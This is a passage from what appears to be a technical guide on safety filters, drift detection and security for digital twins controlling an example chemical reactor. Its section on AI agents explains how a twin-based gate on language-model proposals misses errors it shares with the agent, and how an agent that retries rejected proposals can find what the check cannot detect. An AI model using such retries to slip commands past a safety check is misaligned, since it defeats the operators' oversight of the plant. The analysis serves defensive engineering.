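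The Simplex architecture has three parts. An advanced controller, such as a twin with an optimiser, runs the plant most of the time and does not have to be verified. A backup controller runs the plant less efficiently but is simple enough to verify. A switch checks each command from the advanced controller and transfers control to the backup if the command fails the check. Zheng and colleagues recommend Simplex for protecting systems with learned components while they run. In their scheme, testing helps set the thresholds at which the switch acts, and verification supplies the limits the switch enforces.

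The example reactor's backup could be a rule that orders full cooling, running on its own hardware with its own thermometer. It would waste coolant and slow production, but an engineer could check it in an afternoon. The switch is harder to get right, because if it acts too late, the backup can't save the vessel. The switch may pass a command only if the plant is certain to end the next step in a state from which the backup can keep it safe. The engineers therefore have to work out which states those are before they decide when the switch should act.

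### The highest temperature that full cooling can hold

Suppose tests show that the coolant's effect, b, is between 0.4 and 0.5, and that disturbances never exceed 0.5 °C per step in either direction. Take a vessel 6 °C above its set point with the valve fully open (u = 2). In the worst case, with the weakest cooling and the largest disturbance, its next temperature is:

1.05 × 6 − 0.4 × 2 + 0.5 = 6.0 °C

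A cooler vessel ends the step below 6 °C. Full cooling can therefore keep the vessel at or below 6 °C indefinitely, as long as the assumptions hold. It can't do the same at 7 °C, because the worst next value is 7.05 °C and the temperature keeps climbing from there. If w is the largest disturbance and b the weakest cooling, the highest limit L that full cooling can hold is:

1.05L − 2b + w = L, so L = 40b − 20w

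With b = 0.5 and no disturbance, this gives the reactor's original point of no return, 20 °C. With b = 0.4 and w = 0.5, it gives 6 °C.

A safety filter can now test any command by calculating the worst temperature it could lead to at the next step. If the vessel is at 5 °C and the twin proposes normal coolant flow (u = 0), the worst next temperature is 1.05 × 5 + 0.5 = 5.75 °C, so the filter allows the command. At 5.5 °C the same command could lead to 6.28 °C, so the filter blocks it.

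A Simplex switch would respond to the refused command by ordering full cooling, after which the temperature could be at most 5.48 °C. A filter can instead change the command by as little as possible. The smallest coolant increase that keeps the worst case at 6 °C is:

u = (1.05 × 5.5 + 0.5 − 6) / 0.4 = 0.69

This interferes less with production, but the vessel may stay right at the limit. Switching to the backup moves the vessel away from the limit sooner, but the engineers then need a rule for handing control back to the twin. If the handback happened at 5.2 °C, a faulty twin would soon push the temperature up again, and the two controllers would keep alternating. The engineers might keep the backup in charge until the vessel is below 3 °C. From 5.5 °C, this takes 40 seconds with b = 0.5 and no disturbance, but just over six minutes if the worst case persists.

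Both designs also need a similar limit to prevent overcooling.

### Control barrier functions

A filter that acts only at the limit can intervene abruptly. A control barrier function lets engineers make it act earlier and more gently. The function, h, measures how far the plant is from the edge of the safe region. It is zero or positive inside the region and negative outside. For the reactor, h = 6 − x. In every safe state, at least one command within the valve's range must satisfy this condition under the worst disturbance and the weakest cooling:

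next h ≥ (1 − γ) × h

The engineers choose γ, the largest fraction of the remaining margin that the plant may lose in one step. It must be above 0 and at most 1. With γ = 1, the condition requires only that the next state be safe, as in the plain filter above. With γ = 0.2, a vessel at 5 °C, which has a margin of 1 °C, must keep at least 0.8 °C of that margin after the next step.

The barrier certificate in the previous section proves something about one fixed controller. A control barrier function leaves the command open and tells the filter which commands are acceptable. For this reactor, full cooling always satisfies the condition, because even in the worst case it makes the margin 5% larger at each step. The table gives the smallest value of u that the filter accepts, rounded up:

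| Temperature above set point | γ = 1 | γ = 0.5 | γ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 °C | Any command | −0.6 | 0.75 |
| 5 °C | −0.5 | 0.63 | 1.38 |
| 5.5 °C | 0.69 | 1.32 | 1.69 |
| 6 °C | 2 | 2 | 2 |

A small γ spreads the intervention over more steps, but it also makes the filter override the twin at temperatures where the plain filter would not. At 4 °C, for example, the filter with γ = 0.2 rejects normal coolant flow even though the vessel couldn't exceed 4.7 °C in the next step.

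The filter needs only a line of arithmetic for one variable, but with many variables it has to solve a small optimisation problem in every cycle to find the acceptable command closest to the proposed one. The engineers must show that the solver always finishes in time, or give the filter a default command for when it doesn't. Finding h also gets harder with more variables, and engineers may need a learned certificate.

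### When an assumption fails

The reactor's filter assumes that an approved command takes effect in the same step. Suppose commands instead arrive ten seconds late, and the vessel is at 5.2 °C with normal coolant flow. The filter approves u = 0 because the worst next value is 5.96 °C. If the worst happens, the filter then orders full cooling, but the valve stays at normal flow for another step:

1.05 × 5.96 + 0.5 = 6.76 °C

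By the time the valve opens, the vessel is above 6 °C, and full cooling may no longer be enough to bring it back. If the largest disturbance continues and the cooling is at its weakest, the temperature reaches 6.80 °C at the next step and keeps rising. The calculations were correct, but each was for the effect of a command that had not yet reached the valve.

The filter can allow for a known delay by first calculating the worst-case temperature when the command arrives. With one step of delay, it has to start refusing normal coolant flow at about 4.5 °C instead of 5.2 °C. A thermometer that may read 0.5 °C low has a similar effect, because the filter has to add 0.5 °C to every reading.

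The range for the coolant's effect matters even more. If deposits reduce the effect to 0.3, the formula gives a limit of 2 °C. A filter still set for an effect of at least 0.4 would keep allowing normal flow at 5 °C, where full cooling might no longer be enough. The filter therefore needs an alarm for when measurements suggest that the plant has left the assumed range. Zheng and colleagues want learned components to output "unknown" when their assumptions fail, instead of a normal-looking value. A filter could switch to the backup when it receives that output.

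Engineers can shorten the delay between checking a command and carrying it out by running the filter on the industrial controller that drives the equipment. In a study in *The International Journal of Advanced Manufacturing Technology*, researchers at two Ecuadorian universities put the final check on the controller of a laboratory bottling module. Nordqvist (2026) explains in *Digital twin lets operators supervise bottling equipment in laboratory test* that an operator could use a 3D twin to start, stop or reset the process or change its settings. Each request went to a Siemens controller, which checked it with its own programmed logic before acting.

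The system completed 99 of 100 command cycles, taking 302 milliseconds on average from the request to the updated display. The request took 42 milliseconds to reach the controller, the equipment took 180 to respond, and the twin took 78 to update. A filter needs the longest possible delay, which these averages don't give. The 99% completion rate also doesn't measure how many bad requests the controller would stop. If the reactor's twin sent a command every ten seconds and lost 1 in 100, it would lose one about every 17 minutes, so the valve's controller would have to handle missing commands as a routine event.

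### Checking set points with an imperfect surrogate

The reactor's filter can test a command with one equation, but many plants need a larger model to predict whether a command will break a limit. *A Digital Twin Framework for Generation-IV Reactors* (Lim, Pylorof and colleagues, 2025) uses a surrogate model to make this prediction in a design for a nuclear reactor cooled by molten salt. No such reactor was available for testing, so a detailed simulation took the place of the plant.

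Once a month, a supervisor trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with a score for each result) proposes hourly power targets for the next month and decides whether to shut down for pump maintenance. A reference governor, which is a safety filter for set points, then runs the surrogate to predict how the plant will respond, and changes a target if the prediction breaks one of three limits. The primary pump must move at least 720 kg of salt per second and the secondary pump at least 1,000 kg, and the temperature at one heat exchanger outlet must not exceed 890 K. Ordinary controllers then adjust the control rods and pumps to reach the approved power.

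In one demonstration, the requested power would have raised the outlet temperature above 890 K. The governor changed the target, but the simulated temperature still exceeded 890 K because the surrogate slightly underestimated it while the power was changing. In a separate year-long run, the surrogate's error in core power stayed below 1%. Lim and colleagues explain that they had judged the surrogate by its average performance, so it is unreliable for decisions close to a limit. The reactor model in the validation example had the same weakness.

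In a second demonstration, Lim and colleagues raised the temperature of the salt returning from the steam generator. The original twin couldn't have detected this, since it measured only core power, which the reactor's controllers held steady. They added a measurement of pump flow and trained a new surrogate on data that included such changes. The governor then lowered the power target at hour 13, but the temperature still broke the limit several times. The governor couldn't have prevented the first breach, because it had no advance information about the change. Lim and colleagues attribute the later breaches to the surrogate's errors and to the governor's map of permitted targets, which they had calculated before updating the surrogate. Engineers should recalculate a filter's limits whenever they change the model behind it.

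The supervisor was also trained on data from the surrogate, because the detailed simulation was too slow. A compressed version of the surrogate could simulate 60 months of operation in about one second. But if the surrogate mispredicts how the plant responds to a power change, the supervisor may learn to rely on that error, which the governor can't detect.

Lim and colleagues suggest adding a buffer to the limits. For instance, if the surrogate's predicted temperature can be 4 K too low, the governor should enforce a limit of 886 K. They propose basing the buffer on expected errors or on the twin's state estimator's calculated uncertainty. However, they warn that this type of estimator can calculate too low an uncertainty when it uses too few samples, and theirs used 20 to 25. The largest error measured during power changes would therefore be a safer basis.

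### Trying an AI agent's actions on the twin

An AI agent built on a language model can propose actions that its developers never listed, so engineers can't check them all in advance. One safeguard is to try each proposal on a twin and send it to the plant only if the simulated result stays within limits. In a keynote at the Automate 2026 trade show, reported by Healthcare Packaging, Siemens executives called for AI suggestions to pass simulation or policy gates before they reach the control layer. This is a recommendation from a vendor of such systems, not evidence of how well the gates work. Zheng and colleagues are more restrictive and want large language models and similar systems to help with perception and planning but not to control the plant directly.

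In *Agentic Physical AI toward a Domain-Specific Foundation Model for Energy Systems* (2025), Lee, Roy and colleagues tested how reliable such proposals can be. They trained a small language model (360 million parameters) to change the power of a simulated pressurised water reactor. The model receives the current power and a target, then writes six numbers that specify the position, timing and speed of two banks of control rods. The simulator runs the command and returns the final power.

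After training on 100,000 simulated examples, the model came within 5% of the target in 1,947 of 2,000 runs (97.4%) and within 1% in 92% of runs. With only 1,000 examples, it came within 5% in 36.9% of runs. A simple rule that scaled the rod movement to the requested power change, with six settings for different cases, came within 5% in 75.8% of runs. Lee and colleagues say that stronger conventional controllers would probably do better than their simplest one, but they had not yet compared the model with those stronger controllers.

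The test was narrower than real operation. Every run began with the rods in the same positions, and the model gave only one command. Lee and colleagues call the test "closed-loop" because the simulator carried out each command, but the model received no feedback during a run. They also scored only the final power, so a command could count as a success even if the reactor passed through an undesirable condition on the way.

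The simulator carried out the commands unfiltered, so the 97.4% describes the agent without a gate. Lee and colleagues propose adding one, in which the model would write dozens of candidate commands in seconds, a twin would test them in parallel, and an operator would choose among them. Judging by their results, even a simple rule could help. The model moved both banks at the same time in 75 runs and failed in 52 of them, which accounts for all but one of the test's 53 failures. Refusing simultaneous moves would have stopped those 52 failures but also blocked the 23 commands that succeeded. Engineers would have to confirm this on new runs, because it is easy to find a rule that fits existing results.

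A gate that used the same simulator would catch all 53 failures in this test, because it would repeat the calculation that decides whether a run succeeds. On a real reactor, it would miss any command that works in the simulator but fails in the plant. The model also learned from that simulator, so its proposals could depend on the simulator's errors.

Some arithmetic shows how much this matters. Suppose an agent makes 20 unsafe proposals and a trial on the twin catches 95% of them. One gets through. Now suppose that half of the 20 come from an error that the agent and the twin share. The twin approves all 10 of those, and the check misses 5% of the other 10:

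10 + 0.05 × 10 = 10.5

If a check catches 95% of unsafe proposals, an average of 1 in 20 reaches the plant. But if 10 of those 20 come from errors that the check shares, it misses all 10, and about 10.5 reach the plant. Improving the check from 95% to 99% on the other proposals would only reduce this to 10.1. Even one shared error among the 20 would nearly double the average number that get through, from 1 to 1.95.

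An agent might propose running the example reactor at 14 °C above the set point to make more product. If the agent and the twin both use a coolant effect of 0.5, they calculate that u = 1.4 will hold the temperature there, well within the valve's range. But if deposits have cut the actual effect to 0.3, holding that temperature would take u = 2.33, which the valve can't deliver, and the reaction runs away. A longer or more detailed trial on the same twin would lead to the same wrong approval.

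A better check uses different evidence, such as the separate physics models in the final check of the reactor controller GURU. A limit based on plant measurements would also help, as long as the twin doesn't calculate it. Separate models can still share data, so the engineers have to trace the source of each model's data.

Retries weaken the gate as well. If an agent rewrites a rejected proposal until the twin accepts it, each unsafe version is another chance for an unsafe command to pass. If each has an independent 5% chance of passing, the probability that at least one of 20 gets through is 64%. Engineers should limit the number of attempts and record the rejections. A run of near-identical proposals may mean that the agent has found the limit of what the twin can detect.

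Other trials of agents in manufacturing don't establish the error rate of such gates. In a 2026 study that Nordqvist summarises, Ding Gao and colleagues used several language-model agents to update a twin when production changed. In an experiment on monitoring and sorting defective parts, this cut changeover and recovery times by 47% compared with conventional methods. That figure measures speed, not how often the agents proposed something harmful. In another study that Nordqvist describes, a robot's movements are planned in simulation before being sent to the robot. Simulation suits a robot arm well because engineers can measure its shape and joints directly, whereas they have no comparable way to see the chemistry inside a reactor.

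### Operators as the final check

Many designs require a person to approve commands, which works only if the person has enough time to review them. The example reactor's twin issues 360 commands an hour, so nobody could review each one. Lim and colleagues' supervisor produces one plan a month, which an operator could study properly, although it contains about 720 hourly targets.

Requiring approval can also delay a command the plant needs. If the largest disturbance persists and the coolant stays at normal flow, the reactor's temperature rises from the set point to more than 6 °C above it in 100 seconds. An operator who has to approve extra cooling might be busy for that long. It is safer to let the filter add cooling without approval and to require approval only for commands that reduce cooling or raise the target temperature.

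Alarms take up the same limited attention. If the filter changes 1% of the twin's commands and raises an alarm each time, the operator gets 3.6 alarms an hour. Investigating each for two minutes takes about 7 minutes an hour, which is manageable for one reactor, but an operator with eight reactors would spend nearly the whole hour on alarms. The load would be worse during a plant-wide upset, when a single cause, such as a warm feed, can trigger every filter at once. Reporting one alarm per episode and showing the measurement that caused it would help.

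Operators may also come to rely on a twin that is usually right. Suppose 5 of its 1,000 recommendations are unsafe, and an operator recognises 4 in 5 unsafe recommendations when examining them carefully. If the operator examines every recommendation, 1 unsafe one gets through. If months of good advice have led the operator to examine only one in four, about 4 get through. The approval records for the two cases would differ by only a few rejections. Engineers can measure how often operators catch unsafe recommendations by inserting known bad ones into training simulator sessions.

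Careful reading doesn't help an operator whose only evidence is the twin's own forecast. In the example with deposits on the cooling surface, the screen would show a steady 14 °C, and a diligent operator would approve the plan. Directly measuring how much heat the coolant is removing could reveal the error.

A better display may reduce mistakes. In the bottling study, 26 undergraduates made fewer operational errors and reported a lower workload with the 3D twin than with a conventional control screen. But all of them used the conventional screen first, so practice may explain part of the improvement. They were also familiar with automation, but they were not experienced operators on a night shift.

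### The cost of refusing good commands

The filter refuses normal coolant flow at 5.5 °C because of what the largest disturbance could do. The disturbance will usually be much smaller. With no disturbance, the vessel would reach only 5.8 °C, and the refusal would be unnecessary.

A check on an agent's proposals can produce many needless refusals because most proposals are safe. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 proposals, of which 20 are unsafe, and the check stops 95% of the unsafe ones but also 2% of the safe ones. It stops 19 unsafe proposals and about 200 safe ones, so more than nine in ten refusals are needless. An operator who keeps seeing the check refuse safe proposals may start to override it or ask the engineers to switch it off.

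Refusing commands unnecessarily can also harm the plant. In Lim and colleagues' simulation, the pumps wore out faster while the reactor was changing power, so an unnecessary change of target adds pump wear as well as losing electricity. Switching to a backup controller also disturbs the process, and operators may have to restart production by hand, which has its own hazards.

Loosening the check reduces these costs but lets more unsafe commands through. At one proposal an hour, 10,000 proposals take about 14 months, so the one unsafe proposal that passes amounts to about 0.9 a year. If each caused a demand on the shutdown, that would already be about three times the allowance calculated earlier for a reactor with a SIL 2 shutdown. The check is therefore too weak to be the only protection, even though it refuses ten good proposals for every bad one. A safety filter behind it could stop some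 of the unsafe commands that get through, provided it doesn't depend on the same model.

Better measurements can make a filter less restrictive without making it less safe. In the formula for the reactor's limit, L = 40b − 20w, reducing the largest disturbance, w, by 0.1 °C raises the limit by 2 °C, and increasing the weakest coolant effect, b, by 0.1 raises it by 4 °C. If engineers install a thermometer on the feed pipe, the filter might predict enough of the disturbance to leave only 0.3 °C per step unexplained. The limit would then rise from 6 to 10 °C, and the filter would no longer have to refuse normal coolant flow at 5.5 °C. Before giving the filter control of the valve, the engineers can run it beside the existing controller for a few weeks, count the commands it would have refused, and check the plant's records to see how many of those were harmless.

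## Detecting drift and updating the twin in service

The reactor's safety filter can hold the vessel below 6 °C only while the coolant's effect, b, is at least 0.4. Deposits will eventually push b below 0.4. Engineers therefore need to notice when the plant has changed and correct the twin without making it worse.

### Why a twin goes out of date

Plants change at different speeds. Deposits might lower b from 0.5 to 0.4 over six months, and cleaning then restores it in an afternoon. Feed from a new supplier may react faster, raising the growth factor above 1.05 between one batch and the next. A replacement thermometer may read half a degree higher than the old one, so the vessel seems to have warmed although nothing inside it has changed.

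Plant staff usually know about the cleaning, the feed and the thermometer in advance. Entering these changes in the twin is much easier than inferring them from temperature data. In 2003 the grid operator MISO lost the use of its state estimator because it lacked a link to feed known changes into the model. Drift detection is for changes that nobody reported. Engineers must then decide when to update the model, how to update it, and whether to accept the result.

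### When to update

The obvious way to detect drift is an alarm on the gap between forecasts and readings, like the one at PUR-1, but noise makes this slow. Suppose b has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 and the coolant flow is 0.5 above normal. Each one-step forecast is then 0.05 °C too low. If noise alone causes errors of about 0.5 °C, no single reading will reveal the change. Averaging 100 independent errors takes 17 minutes and reduces the noise to 0.05 °C, still as large as the effect. Averaging 400 reduces it to 0.025 °C but takes 67 minutes, and setting the alarm to trigger sooner would cause more false alarms.

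A fixed threshold for prediction error is also hard to justify, as Chen and colleagues argue in their review of real-time twins. The error may be only weakly related to how well the plant is controlled, and its normal size can change with operating conditions or after an update.

Another option is to monitor how well the controller performs. Mallick, Boca de Giuli and colleagues (2026), in *Integrated Online Monitoring and Adaptation of Process Model Predictive Controllers*, tested this on a simulated district heating network. For each 12-hour window, a program calculated the average and variance of efficiency, cost, limit violations and heat demand. It measured how far these were from their values over 35 days of acceptable operation, and acted only if the deviation persisted for three days. It first retuned the controller, and refitted the model only if retuning failed. Retuning was enough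 when the supply water was 1 °C cooler than commanded, and when demand moved slightly outside the model's training range. A larger shift in demand required refitting the model.

This avoids many unnecessary updates, but retuning leaves the model wrong, which matters if operators also rely on its forecasts. Three days may suit a heating network, but the reactor can run away in minutes, so its filter and shutdown have to protect it until the update arrives.

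### The Antwerp gantry crane

Mertens and Denil, at the University of Antwerp, tested whether ordinary validation metrics can detect drift during normal operation. Their laboratory crane, about 50 cm tall and 70 cm wide, lifts a small container, moves it sideways and lowers it. Its twin plans each sideways move to leave the container swinging as little as possible. A program also simulates each move and compares the simulated cart position, cart speed and rope angle with the measurements, so every move serves as a validation experiment.

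For each metric, Mertens and Denil set the alarm threshold at the highest value in 10 normal runs. This is simple, but an eleventh normal run has a 1 in 11 chance of exceeding the threshold and causing a false alarm, by the same reasoning as in conformal prediction. With five metrics on three quantities, false alarms would be even more common if any one of them could trigger an update. Mertens and Denil suggest a majority vote.

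In simulation, they made the rope up to 10% too long or too short, and every metric rose with the size of the error. On the real crane they wanted to imitate worn bearings, which slow the cart. Tightening the cart's screws proved hard to repeat exactly, so they left the crane alone and raised the top speed in its model by 2, 5, 10, 15 or 20%. The table shows roughly how large this speed error had to be before each metric detected it:

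| Metric | Cart position | Cart speed | Rope angle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average relative error | 2% | 5% | Not reliable |
| Root mean square error | 10% | 5% | 15% |
| Mean normalised distance | 10% | 10% | 20% |
| Maximum relative error | Not reliable | Larger errors only | Larger errors only |
| Total normalised distance | Not reliable | Not reliable | Not reliable |

So the simulation did not reliably show which metrics would work, though it tested a different fault. Mertens and Denil suspect the problem lies in their substitute for wear, a higher top speed in the model, because it also changes the planned path and each path may need its own threshold. An engineer copying the method should try the metrics on the real plant before choosing one.

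They then corrected the model by searching for the top speed that best reproduced the measured motion. The true value was 0.282 metres per second. Estimates from 50 runs averaged 0.294, which is about 4% too high (the paper gives 2.4%), with a standard deviation of 0.024. A better starting guess brought the average to 0.279 and the standard deviation to 0.01. The spread is the bigger problem, because the twin would normally re-estimate from the single run that set off the alarm. An error of one standard deviation, 0.024, is 8.5% of the true speed, so an update from one run could be less accurate than the model it replaced.

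### Changed plant or faulty sensor

An alarm shows that the model and the readings disagree, but either could be at fault. Suppose the reactor's thermometer starts to read 1 °C low. Writing r for the reading, so that x = r + 1, the reactor's equation becomes:

next r = 1.05r − 0.5u + w + 0.05

This is exactly what a good thermometer would show if a warm feed were adding 0.05 °C per step. Under the control rule from the first section, the display settles at 0.25 °C above the set point, a small but visible sign of trouble. If the twin now updates its model to include a warm feed, it will cool a little more and bring the display to the set point. The twin will then forecast the readings perfectly, but the vessel will be 1 °C too warm and the only evidence of the fault will be gone.

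Klymenko (2026) proves in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry* that no test on a single sensor's readings can separate a shift in the process from an equal shift in the sensor, unless the shift is faster than the process can move. At the set point, with minimum coolant and the largest disturbance the filter allows for, the reactor warms by 1.5 °C per step. A jump of 5 °C in one step must therefore be a fault in the sensor or the data, but a drift of 0.01 °C per step could also be a change in the process.

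A second kind of measurement can show whether the sensor or the process has changed. Klymenko tested a method for telling them apart on a simulated tank and heated vessel, with 2,942 process changes, sensor faults and data errors. With one sensor, the method correctly attributed only 2 of the 207 slow sensor drifts it detected, and attributed 176 to the process. With a second sensor that measured how fast the quantity was changing, it correctly attributed 198 of 213. Real sensors sometimes share faults, which the simulation did not include. When Klymenko injected faults into recordings from a water rig, false alarms rose from 0.22 to 3.6 an hour, far too many to update the twin after every alarm.

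*Attributing Sensor Deviations to Degradation, Weather, or Attack in Oilfield Digital Twins* (2026) adds weather and deliberate manipulation as possible causes of the same deviation, and reports that some sensor faults are indistinguishable from an attack. While the cause is unknown, the safest course is to freeze the model, widen the filter's allowance for sensor error and send someone to check the thermometer.

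### How to update

If the twin's equations are right and only their parameters have changed, engineers can re-estimate the parameters. If the equations omit something, engineers can add a learned correction. A neural network doesn't separate equations from parameters, so engineers have to adjust its weights. Chen and colleagues warn in their review that operating data may fit more than one explanation of the drift. For example, a stuck valve can look like a drop in b.

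*Adaptive Nonlinear Control with Online Identification and Receding-Horizon Optimization* (2026) lists signs that updating the parameter estimates won't be enough. The error may stay large after refitting, or shrink on the data used for fitting but not on later data. The estimates may repeatedly reach their permitted limits, or jump when the data window moves slightly. If engineers allow b to range from 0.2 to 0.5 and the estimate stays at 0.2, they should inspect the valve. Repeated refitting is the wrong response, and the paper's alternatives are a cautious backup controller, a narrower operating range, a stop, or a revised model.

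### Updating a neural network while it controls

*A Continual Validation, Updating, and Decision-Making Framework for Self-Adaptive Digital Twins* (Chen, Tsai and colleagues, Northwestern University, 2026) reports the most complete test of all three decisions. The researchers used a neural network with 187,278 weights to predict a simulated plant's behaviour for a predictive controller, and abruptly changed that behaviour at steps 200 and 1,500 of a 3,000-step run.

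Their drift detector watches gradients. Training a network means calculating, for every weight, how much the forecast error would change if that weight changed slightly. That figure is the gradient. In a stable plant the gradients fluctuate around fixed averages, and after a change they tend to lean one way. The reactor's model shows why this can work better than watching the average error. With squared error as the measure:

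gradient for b = 2 × (actual − predicted) × u

Suppose b has dropped from 0.5 to 0.4 and u alternates between 1 and −1. The forecast errors then alternate between 0.1 and −0.1 °C and average zero, but the gradient is 0.2 every time.

Chen and colleagues smooth the gradients of one output layer and combine them into a single measure of distance from normal, which they calibrated on 700 steps without drift. The detector signalled drift at step 207, seven steps after the first change. The system then collected 100 steps of new data and trained an idle copy of the network while the live copy stayed in control.

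A hundred steps are far too few to determine 187,278 weights. Retraining them all risks fitting noise and erasing what the network learned about other conditions. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and adds to each layer a small correction, the product of two thin matrices. For a layer with 100 inputs and 100 outputs, the smallest such correction has 200 adjustable numbers instead of 10,000. The smallest corrections for this whole network had 2,670, or 1.4% of the original number of weights.

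The idle copy then had to pass a test on 30 further steps it had not trained on. At each step, a program subtracted the live copy's error from the idle copy's. It resampled these differences 10,000 times to estimate how much their average could vary by chance, using blocks of three because neighbouring steps resemble each other. The idle copy went live only if its error was lower at the 5% significance level. Otherwise training continued with more data, and after three failures in a row the system could stop and call for a person.

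In the first run, the new model took over at step 356. Chen and colleagues repeated the experiment 30 times with different random noise. When the system retrained every weight, it missed the second change in 9 runs with validation and 12 without. With low-rank updates it missed none and gave false alarms in 3 runs. Updating only the last layer led to false alarms in 23. The update method can therefore impair the system's ability to detect the next change. Zero misses in 30 runs is encouraging, but the true miss rate could still be nearly 10%, and every run contained the same two changes.

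### The cost of waiting

The old model stayed in control for 156 steps after the first change, mostly while the system collected data for training and validation. Some simpler methods, which adjusted the last layer or a low-rank correction at every step without validation, generally tracked the target better and broke fewer constraints over the whole run. Adjusting all the weights at every step did worse than any other form of updating. Validation made little difference to average accuracy, but it prevented some very bad runs when the system retrained every weight.

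On the reactor's ten-second cycle, 156 steps would take 26 minutes. The detector then needed another 700 steps to learn what was normal for the new model, so the plant would have no drift alarm for almost two more hours. A second change during that time would also contaminate the data that define "normal". Chen and colleagues assume that large changes don't follow each other so closely, but they might in a chemical plant, where operators often clean the vessel, replace sensors and switch feed during the same shutdown.

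Their second test was a metal-printing process, in which a laser melts steel as a nozzle adds it. The process was itself a simulation. The twin forecast the temperature and depth of the molten pool and chose the laser's power, while the properties of the steel gradually changed. The table shows how often the pool was deeper than its limit:

| Method | Steps over the limit |
|---|---|
| No updates | 46% |
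| Low-rank update at every step, no validation | 18% |
| Low-rank update after an alarm, with validation | 15.5% |

Validated updating did better this time, because the network that changed at every step had adapted too closely to the middle of each layer and overshot the target temperature when a new layer began. The better approach therefore depends on the process, and two simulations can't establish a general rule. Even in the best result, the violation rate was about three times the 5% that the controller was meant to allow.

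Some of the alarms occurred without any new change in the steel, because the rising nozzle created conditions that the network's latest training data did not cover. Such alarms require more varied data or a limit on where the twin may operate, but not necessarily new weights.

### What an acceptance test should ask

Passing Chen and colleagues' test means that the new model is better than the old one, but it may still be too inaccurate to use. If deposits have left the reactor's live model with a maximum error of 5 °C, an update with a maximum error of 4 °C could pass easily and still exceed the 2 °C tolerance. Engineers should require an update to pass the test and meet the tolerance.

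Repeated attempts also weaken the test, because an update that is no better than the live model has a 5% chance of passing a single attempt but a 14% chance of passing at least one of three independent attempts. The validation data also come from a plant that the old model was controlling, so they can't be used to test what happens when the new model's commands affect its own readings. Chen and colleagues acknowledge this gap and give no formal guarantee of stability. Monitoring has to continue after an update because even a model that passes fairly may be wrong within a week.

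### A change-control procedure

Engineers can handle most updates with the same routine:

1. Give the candidate model a version number. Store its training data, its settings, the reason for the update and the plant's condition, such as the number of days since the last cleaning.
2. Test it on retained cases, including the hot-vessel experiments and simulated cooling failures that recent data don't contain. Label each case with the plant's condition at the time, because a correct model of a fouled vessel should fail a test recorded on a clean one.
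3. Recalculate the stability margins and the filter's limits for the new model. Then run it in parallel with the live one and compare their forecasts and proposed commands.
4. Have an engineer who did not prepare the update approve it and tell the operators what will change. Give it limited authority at first.
5. Keep a way back, and rehearse it.

Restoring the previous version of the twin needs some thought, since it may no longer suit the plant. In the earlier example, a twin tuned to a fouled vessel became unstable once staff had cleaned the cooling surface. If engineers updated the model after the cleaning and then restored the old version because of an unrelated bug, they would bring the instability back. A cautious fixed controller that is stable across the whole expected range is a safer fallback.

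Engineers cannot approve a parameter update every ten seconds, so for small, frequent corrections they can assess a range in advance and let the twin adjust the parameter within it. The reactor's filter already covers any b from 0.4 to 0.5. If the controller is also stable throughout that range, an update from 0.48 to 0.47 needs only a log entry.

### When to reopen the safety assessment

An update should reopen the assessment when it changes something that the safety argument relies on. For the reactor, that suggests the following:

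| Change | Reopen? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| b re-estimated at 0.45 | No | Inside the assessed range |
| b re-estimated at 0.35 | Yes | Full cooling can hold only 4 °C, not 6 °C |
| Neural network retrained | In part | Proofs about the old weights no longer apply, though a filter that doesn't use the network still does |
| New input or new term in the model | Yes | Its failures need a hazard analysis |
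| Thermometer replaced with the same type | No, after calibration | Same accuracy and response time |
| Thermometer replaced with a slower type | Yes | Readings are older, so fewer gains are stable |
| Faster computer for the twin | Yes | A controller that compensates for the old delay may become unstable |
| Feed outside the tested range | Yes | The model has no validation there |
| Wider limits on the twin's commands | Yes | Its errors can do more harm |
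| New alarm threshold or acceptance test | Yes | It affects every later update |

Operating experience can justify reopening the assessment even if nobody has changed anything. The earlier calculation for a SIL 2 shutdown allowed the twin to cause one demand every three years and four months. Two such demands in the first year would be a good reason to reconsider that estimate.

Small updates can also add up. If each new version's forecasts are allowed to differ from the last version's by 0.2 °C, ten approved updates could use up the whole 2 °C tolerance without any one of them looking significant. Engineers should therefore compare every candidate with both the version now running and the version the assessors examined.

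## Protecting the twin and its data from attack

The alarms and acceptance tests that catch drift are designed for accidental errors. An attacker can choose errors that pass these checks, and can cause several at once. Engineers therefore have to work out who could change the twin's data, model or commands, as well as how often each goes wrong by itself.

### What a twin adds to the plant's exposure

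A twin that moves a valve needs a network path in both directions, and an intruder who takes over its computer can use the path back to the plant. Voas, Mell and colleagues (2025) point out in their report for NIST, *Security and Trust Considerations for Digital Twin Technology*, that having many scattered sensors and controllers could keep an intruder from seeing or controlling the whole plant. A twin removes that obstacle by bringing the data and controls together. It may also make the controls easier to use, since an intruder could request a target temperature without knowing how to position the valve.

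The twin also describes the plant's weaknesses. A stolen copy of the example reactor's twin would reveal the point of no return and how much delay makes the loop unstable. *Security Attacks and Solutions for Digital Twins* (2022) warned that twins could leak such knowledge. In *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies note that network diagrams and safety documents stay valuable to attackers for years, while temperature and pressure readings are usually short-lived. However, a model trained on these readings may retain them in statistical form. Engineers should therefore guard a trained model as carefully as the plant's drawings.

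An attacker may be able to mislead the twin without reaching its computer, by feeding it false data. *iFAN Ecosystem* (2026) describes a demonstration in which researchers gave a simulated nuclear plant's cooling-water sensor a false reading of 200 °C instead of about 14.8 °C. The false value passed through a real controller and appeared in the twin. A simple range check would reject 200 °C, but *Information-Theoretic Digital Twins for Stealthy Attack Detection in Industrial Control Systems* (Kreso and Khazrak, 2026) explains that false values within the normal range are much harder to detect.

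### False readings, altered models and forged commands

Suppose the example reactor's twin receives a false temperature reading that always equals the set point, while a warm feed adds 0.2 °C per step. The twin leaves the coolant at normal flow, and its forecasts match the readings exactly. After 5½ minutes the vessel is more than 16 °C above the set point, and full cooling can no longer bring the temperature back down. A safety filter that uses the same reading would approve every command.

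If someone alters the model instead, the twin computes wrong results from correct readings. The filter's limit was 6 °C, based on a coolant effect of at least 0.4 and disturbances of up to 0.5 °C per step. Changing the stored 0.4 to 0.5 raises the limit to 10 °C, so the filter would let the vessel reach temperatures from which it may not recover. The twin's forecasts needn't change, because only the filter uses that number.

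False training data can alter a model through its normal updates. The acceptance test may not catch this, because the test data usually come from the same sensors as the training data. *Physics-Attested Federated Learning* (2026) proposes checking training data against the physics of the process when several sites train a shared model. It reports that nobody had studied such a check on the standard industrial testbeds, or run tests there with coordinated false data designed to stay within physical limits.

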